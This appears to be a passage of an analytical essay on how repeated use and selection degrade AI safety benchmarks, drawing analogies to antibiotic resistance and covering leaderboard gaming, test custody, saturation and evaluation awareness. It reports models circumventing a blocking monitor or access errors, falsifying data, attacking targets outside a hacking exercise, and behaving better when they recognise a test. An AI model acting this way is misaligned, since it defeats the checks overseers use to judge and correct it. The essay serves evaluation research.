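*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that Arena let companies test several unreleased variants in private without publishing all the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43, counting those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

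To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted models of their own:

- Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.
- Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates on internal measures, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

They also ran a simulation, but it is hard to use because one passage gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives it as about 50 points from 20.

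Arena replied that this simulation rested on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants differ. It estimated that the gain from private testing was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It said the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

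Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena has a good case on luck. The identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of around 20 points, so a 17-point difference between them means little, and a lucky score will fall back as more people vote.

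But new votes can't correct a difference that voters really see. If one of 27 variants is more flattering than the rest, and voters like flattery, it will keep its lead however many people vote. That makes it the "best" model only if the goal was to measure popularity. The 38-point difference between the two larger models may have been one that voters really saw, though the models' margins of error overlapped slightly.

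Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by Arena's first response for another reason. If companies can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, they have an incentive to do so, and the public never learns how the others did.

Arena measures what people like, not safety, so a company that picks its most popular variant may be doing what its customers want. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't show that Meta used those scores to choose its model. They did establish that a large developer can have dozens of variants ready to test at once. If a developer ran 27 unsafe variants through a safety test, and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed.

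Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants at a time, for example three. In the safety example, a limit of three variants in total would reduce the chance of a false pass from 94% to 27%. Limiting only how many variants a company tests at once would slow the search but not stop it.

### When the developer knows what the test contains

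Unlike bacteria, which can't prepare for a drug they haven't encountered, a developer can prepare for a test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

An evaluator and a developer each know only some of the many tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score models. The developer then builds whatever model it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks that matter, but the developer cares only about the published score.

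If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every important task, no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. It may even work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because it doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows about.

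The effect weakens with reuse, since each round reveals some of the evaluator's tasks. In one version of the model, society's loss from the developer's specialising is at most

4B × m ÷ (m + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter, m is the number the developer has seen so far, and B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. Suppose N is 400. If the evaluator reveals eight tasks a round, then after 50 rounds the developer has seen 400, counting repeats, and the limit is half its maximum. If the evaluator reveals one task a round, it is 11%. But a score based on one task is nearly three times as noisy as a score based on eight.

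Truong and colleagues found that the evaluator can recover by continually finding and filling gaps in its collection, for example after users complain about a failure the test missed. They checked this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, where the evaluator knew about only four of eight underlying skills. Society's loss kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but rose at first and then fell when the evaluator made them.

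This adds a condition to the earlier conclusion about rotating tests. Strict alternation between two tests did better than random choice, but only on the assumption that nobody prepared for the next test. If the developer's staff know that test B follows test A, they can tune their models for B in advance. Whoever sets the order should keep it secret from them. (No doctor needs to hide next month's drug from bacteria.)

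Truong and colleagues model how widely a developer spreads its effort across capabilities, and their simulation gives the developer a fixed budget of skill to divide. Their model doesn't include a pass mark or an AI that behaves well only during tests. They do think their results matter for safety testing, where nobody has yet thought of many of the risks. They deliberately keep the model simple by assuming that the developer cares only about its score, but a real developer has more at stake.

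### Who pays for overuse

When a doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, the resulting resistance mostly harms future patients, few of whom will ever meet that doctor.

A developer that overuses its own private test suffers much more of the harm itself than a doctor who overprescribes antibiotics, because the developer's later decisions will depend on a worse test. In that respect, it should be a better steward than the doctor. A developer that overuses a public benchmark is closer to the doctor's position, since every other developer shares the harm.

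A doctor gains nothing when bacteria survive treatment, but a developer can profit when an unsafe model passes a safety benchmark, because it can sell the model and show the result to customers and regulators as evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would earn a developer $100 million, and that an undetected fault has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs the developer $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. The developer's expected gain is $90 million, but the release has an expected net loss of $160 million when everyone is counted. A developer can do this harm without being dishonest if it stops looking for faults once the results suit it.

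Stewardship programmes assume that the prescriber has no wish for the drug to fail, so they rely heavily on advice, feedback and an infection specialist down the corridor. Those are weak protections against somebody who gains from the failure. This is the main reason for giving some tests to an outside custodian, who would hold the items, run the test and keep the developer's staff from seeing it. (The arguments about custody here are inferences from the incentives, and don't come from a trial of any such arrangement.)

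Moving the test to another building isn't enough, as Arena shows. Arena was already independent of the companies whose models it ranked, and it still let them test dozens of variants. A custodian of a safety test would also need to:

- limit how many candidates a developer can submit for one release;
- publish how many it submitted, including those that failed;
- earn the same fee whether a model passes or fails.

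Developers would also have to be prevented from testing a model with several custodians and using whichever result they like. If an unsafe model has an independent 10% chance of passing each of four custodians' tests, it has a 34% chance of passing at least one.

Outsiders find it harder to check a private test, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. The fault in R-Judge's scoring was discovered because anyone could examine the benchmark. A custodian could reduce this problem by publishing the scoring rule and retired items, and keeping only the current items secret.

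### Developers need a truthful test too

The case for custody may make developers sound more indifferent to safety than they are. A company that releases a deceptive or dangerous model can lose customers, face lawsuits and have to withdraw its product. It probably also uses the model to write code and run experiments, so its own staff may be the first people harmed. A test that passes bad models does little to help the company avoid these problems.

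Boudry goes further and suggests that the market favours safety. When a model shows deception or some other bad trait, its developer retrains it and selects against that trait in later releases, and customers and regulators put strong pressure on developers to produce obedient and helpful systems. Anthropic keeps its monitoring and audits out of day-to-day tuning, which fits this view.

This reply is convincing for faults that show up quickly and people can trace to the company. A model that insults customers, for example, will cost its developer money within days. The reply is much less convincing for rare disasters, slow harms, and damage that falls mainly on people who aren't customers. Retraining also works only on the signs of a fault that somebody has noticed, so developers face the breeder's problem with invisible traits again.

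Some research on simplified races between developers suggests that much depends on who bears the risk. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe choice always brings a larger reward within a single round, but a player who makes it often is more likely to suffer a setback after winning. The paper's theoretical benchmark predicts that when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is to choose the unsafe option every time. At 60%, it is to start with the unsafe option and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start with the safe option and then copy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to competitive pressure as another influence. Games this simple can't predict what a company will do, but they support the idea that developers will guard against a risk more carefully if they expect to suffer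 the consequences themselves.

A developer wants accurate information for its own decisions and good results to show other people, and it can get these from different tests. Its need for accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable public benchmark, because it could maintain the internal tests it relies on while letting the public one wear out. An outside custodian matters most for tests whose results the company gives to customers, regulators and the public, who have no internal test to compare them with, and is least necessary for the tests a company uses to find and fix faults, where secrecy would mostly get in the way of its engineers.

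## Telling a safer model from one that only passes the test

A model can score well on a benchmark without being safe, even if an outside custodian makes sure the score was obtained fairly. When benchmark scores rise over several years, the models may have become safer, the benchmark may have become easier for unsafe models to pass, or both. Hospitals face a similar question when a drug seems to be failing, but a laboratory can usually answer it within days.

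### Measuring resistance

To measure resistance, a technician puts bacteria from a patient in a row of small wells containing the drug, with the concentration doubling from one well to the next. After a night in an incubator, the wells with too little drug are cloudy with bacteria and the rest are clear. The lowest concentration that prevents visible growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration. If it is above a published limit, the laboratory reports the bacteria as resistant. In resistance surveillance, health agencies pool these results from many hospitals to see where and how fast a drug is losing its effect.

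The method works because anyone can see whether bacteria have grown, but a model's safety can't be observed that directly. To measure a test's false-pass rate, a developer has to know which candidates are unsafe without relying on the test, and it needs the test because it has no easy way of knowing that.

Developers can partly check whether a benchmark still catches unsafe models by planting faults. Laboratories routinely check their methods on a control strain whose response to the drug they already know, and a developer could keep a deliberately unsafe model for the same purpose. If that model starts passing, something has gone wrong with the items or the grading. But an old control model can't reveal a way of passing that only newer models have, so the developer has to plant the fault in newer models too. Suppose it plants the same fault in 50 models from last year's family and 50 from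 this year's, and 5 of the first group pass but 15 of the second do. The false-pass rate for that fault has risen from 10% to 30%, which is unlikely to be chance. This method's weakness is that a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

A counterpart to surveillance would be a shared record of faults that people found after release, listing the tests each model had passed. It would miss any fault that nobody noticed. (The comparisons with laboratory practice here are inferences, and the worked figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

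### Five reasons for a higher score

A safety score can rise because the model is safer. It can also rise because the developer picked a candidate that scored well by chance, because test items leaked into the training data, or because the developer tuned the model narrowly to the test. The model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The table shows what a developer would expect to see in each case.

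| Explanation | Fresh items of the same kind | A different test of the same property | Behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Score holds up | Better | Better |
| Chance selection | Score falls back a little | No better than the other candidates | No better than the other candidates |
| Leaked items | Score falls | No gain | No gain |
| Narrow tuning | Score falls if the tuning was to particular items, holds up if it was to the format | Little or no gain | Better only on requests that resemble the test |
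| Evaluation awareness | Score holds up | Score holds up if the model recognises the test | Worse than on tests it recognises |

Fresh items expose luck and leaks but not, as noted earlier, a trick that works on every item of the same kind.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests that the company built after the model had finished training, so their items could not have leaked into its training data. In the first, after a second model had blocked an action as unsafe, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the second, when the model met a warning or an access error during office work, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than a high score on a familiar test, but they don't rule out evaluation awareness.

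The choice of items can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built one of its main sets of safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all prompts, and their failures are independent. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first model would score near 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is safer. Such a test is useful for checking whether developers have fixed old faults, but it exaggerates the difference between an old model and a new one.

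### A model that scores 98%

Suppose a developer has used the same 5,000-item test for years, and its newest model passes 98% of the items. The developer writes 5,000 new items by the same procedure. It also sends 5,000 real user requests to the newest model and its predecessor, and has reviewers grade the responses. To compare the difficulty of the old and new items, it gives both sets to a retired model whose training ended before the test existed.

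| Model | Old items | Fresh items | Real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired model | 80% | 78% | Not measured |
| Predecessor | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| New model | 98% | 91% | 82% |

The new model scores seven points lower on the fresh items than on the old ones. The retired model scored two points lower, and nobody could have fitted it to the old items, so the fresh ones are probably about two points harder. Luck in choosing the best of 20 candidates would add no more than about 0.7 points to the gap on a test of this size.

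Leaks matter little in this case. A search finds 1,000 of the old items in the training data. The model passes all of those and 97.5% of the other 4,000, so the leak raised its score by about half a point, though the search may have missed reworded copies. That leaves nearly four points unexplained. The most likely cause is narrow tuning to the old items, perhaps because engineers read the failures each month and wrote training examples to match.

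The new model scores nine points lower on real requests than on fresh items, whereas its predecessor scored only four points lower. Both models answered the same requests, so the difficulty of the requests doesn't easily explain why the gap more than doubled. The new model may have learned the test's format, or it may behave better when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness). To help tell which, the developer could rewrite some of the failed requests, once as an obvious test in an unfamiliar format and once in the test's usual format. If the model fails the first version and passes the second, it has probably learned the format. If it passes both, evaluation awareness is more likely.

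Failures on the old items fell from 10% to 2%, but failures on real requests went from 17% to 18%, a difference small enough to be chance. The developer has some evidence that the new model is better at this kind of test, but no evidence that it is safer in use.

OpenAI has compared models on real work in much this way. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's endings and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%.

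The simulation wasn't perfectly realistic. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

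### What surveys of benchmarks show

A developer can often see that a benchmark has stopped separating models without knowing why. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this loss, called saturation, in 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the best score on each benchmark with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

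An index near 1 means the top five models are too close to tell apart. The index was high (at least 0.7) for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items. If the best model scores 98% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth best scores 96%, the test has an index of 0.80 when treated as having about 32 items, but about 0.001 when all 1,000 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

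Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the past two years, a trend that was not statistically significant on its own. But when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and size were the two most consistent predictors. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with private items did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping items secret.

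None of this shows that repeated use made the benchmarks less informative. Scores also bunch at the top when models have mastered a task, and Akhtar and colleagues say their analysis can't identify the cause. The benchmarks they studied mostly measure capabilities such as reasoning and coding, rather than safety.

Safety benchmarks have a different weakness, which is how little they cover. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined prompts. Only two were designed to be able to reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A model could improve on most of these benchmarks while becoming more dangerous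 in some way that none of them tests.

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to harm in use, because people make some kinds of request far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. Self-harm came up in 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content in 5.93%. That works out to about one unrefused request in 91,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (I recalculated these figures because two of the published products, including the one for sexual content, don't match the numbers they come from.) The estimated exposure therefore differs about 800-fold, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points.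 Severity also matters, since a single bad response about self-harm may do far more damage than one about sexual content.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. The simplest way is to ask models which transcripts come from tests and which from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

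The choice of transcripts can distort these scores. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none. They adjusted their main results to reduce this bias. Their results measure how well models can spot a test when asked, but a model that can do so may seldom think about it unprompted.

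A second approach is to look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a nearly final version of Astra for OpenAI. At the second-highest reasoning setting, it found expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the highest setting. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives an earlier figure of 14% for GPT-5, but that counts only awareness of an alignment test, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer figures.

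Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo said these low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time.

A model can also be aware of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on six models with public weights, which each gave 3,000 responses to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed no awareness of being tested. The models may not have noticed the test, or they may have noticed and not written it down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes awareness as significant and not always verbalised, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists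 as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Researchers look for a model's unspoken awareness of being tested in its internal activity. The newest such figures, from November 2026, are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far this awareness had shaped the model's behaviour. The judge linked awareness to a definite choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

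A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

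Some apparent effects of test awareness may have other causes. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it showed awareness of being tested, but Apollo Research traced this to differences between test scenarios. Experiments that change awareness directly are more convincing. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signals of being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed.

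### Awareness without earlier selection

Evaluation awareness and antibiotic resistance arise differently. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, examines a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test responses in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage, even though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't started saying this everywhere.

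A model can therefore recognise a safety test it has never seen, even if nobody has used that test to select models. The developer may see the same misleading scores that resistance would produce, but this isn't resistance, because using the test didn't cause it. Some bacteria can also survive a drug they have never encountered. Penicillin, for instance, attacks the cell wall, so it can't harm bacteria that have none. But those bacteria are the same whether or not the drug is present, whereas a model that recognises a test can behave differently during the test than afterwards.

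Keeping a test secret, using it rarely or alternating it with others won't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Those measures protect the test items, but the model may be responding to a feature most tests share, such as a scenario that is too neat. OpenAI says developers can treat results from tests where a model reasons about being graded much like results from tests it saw in training.

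Recognising a test doesn't always help a model pass it. In one scenario, where a safety board reviews the model's survey answers, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight and reward during this stage of training, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall. In many of the alignment tests, the rate either rose or stayed similarly high. Later safety training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing this reasoning down.

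Selection could still make awareness more common once it exists. OpenAI points out that companies turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then try to raise their models' scores on those tests. If some models avoid misbehaving only where they expect someone to notice, this practice could keep favouring those models.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to isolate the effect of repeated model selection on a real safety benchmark. Eicher's simulation varied selection but used imaginary models. Gallego's experiment used real models but scored the speed of computer programs. The study of saturation compared benchmarks that differ in age, size and much else.

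A decisive study would need three things that developers rarely combine in public: a log of every selection decision, a test that the developer really does reuse, and a fresh test that stays sealed until the end. It could run as follows:

1. Write 16,000 items by one procedure and divide them at random. Set aside 1,000 to reuse, 10,000 to use once each, and 5,000 to seal. An outside organisation keeps the sealed items.
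2. Start 30 families of models from the same checkpoint and assign them at random to three groups of ten.
3. In each of ten rounds, train eight candidates per family and keep one as the parent of the next round. The first group keeps the best scorer on the 1,000 reused items, the second keeps the best scorer on 1,000 new items, and the third chooses at random.
4. Log every candidate, every score, and what anyone saw before making a choice. Save the discarded models too.
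5. Open the sealed test after the last round and run it once on the starting checkpoint and all the final models.

Suppose the starting checkpoint passes 85% of the sealed items, and the groups end like this:

| How researchers chose each parent | Final score on the items used for choosing | Final score on the sealed items |
|---|---|---|
| Same 1,000 items every round | 96% | 90% |
| 1,000 new items every round | 93% | 92% |
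| At random | None used | 85% |

Selection would have improved the models in the first two groups. Reusing the items would have reduced the real improvement by two points and made the final score six points too high. The second group is needed to separate the effect of reusing a test from the effect of selecting on any test.

The number of families matters more than the number of items, because each family is a single trial of the whole process. If sealed scores typically varied by three points from family to family, detecting a difference of about four points would take ten families per group, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 36. Even the ten-family design needs 2,400 training runs, so the researchers would have to use small models or short runs, and the result might not hold for the largest models.

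Sealed items of the same kind would reveal tuning to the reused items, but not tuning to the format, so the researchers should also seal a test in another format and a set of real requests. To measure false passes, they could plant a known fault in the starting checkpoint, such as a habit of falsifying one fictional company's accounts, and repeat the experiment. At the end, they could check for the fault directly and count the models that passed but still had it. They should also measure evaluation awareness at the start and end. If it rose as much in the families chosen at random as in the others, selection on the test would not be the cause of the rise.

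A developer could run a cheaper version during its ordinary work. It would seal a test today, log its decisions for a year, then run the sealed test on every checkpoint it had saved, including the rejected ones. If scores on the old test rose further above scores on the sealed test with each round of selection, the developer would have good reason to suspect that reuse had caused the gap. It couldn't be sure, because leaks or changes in training during that year could produce the same pattern.
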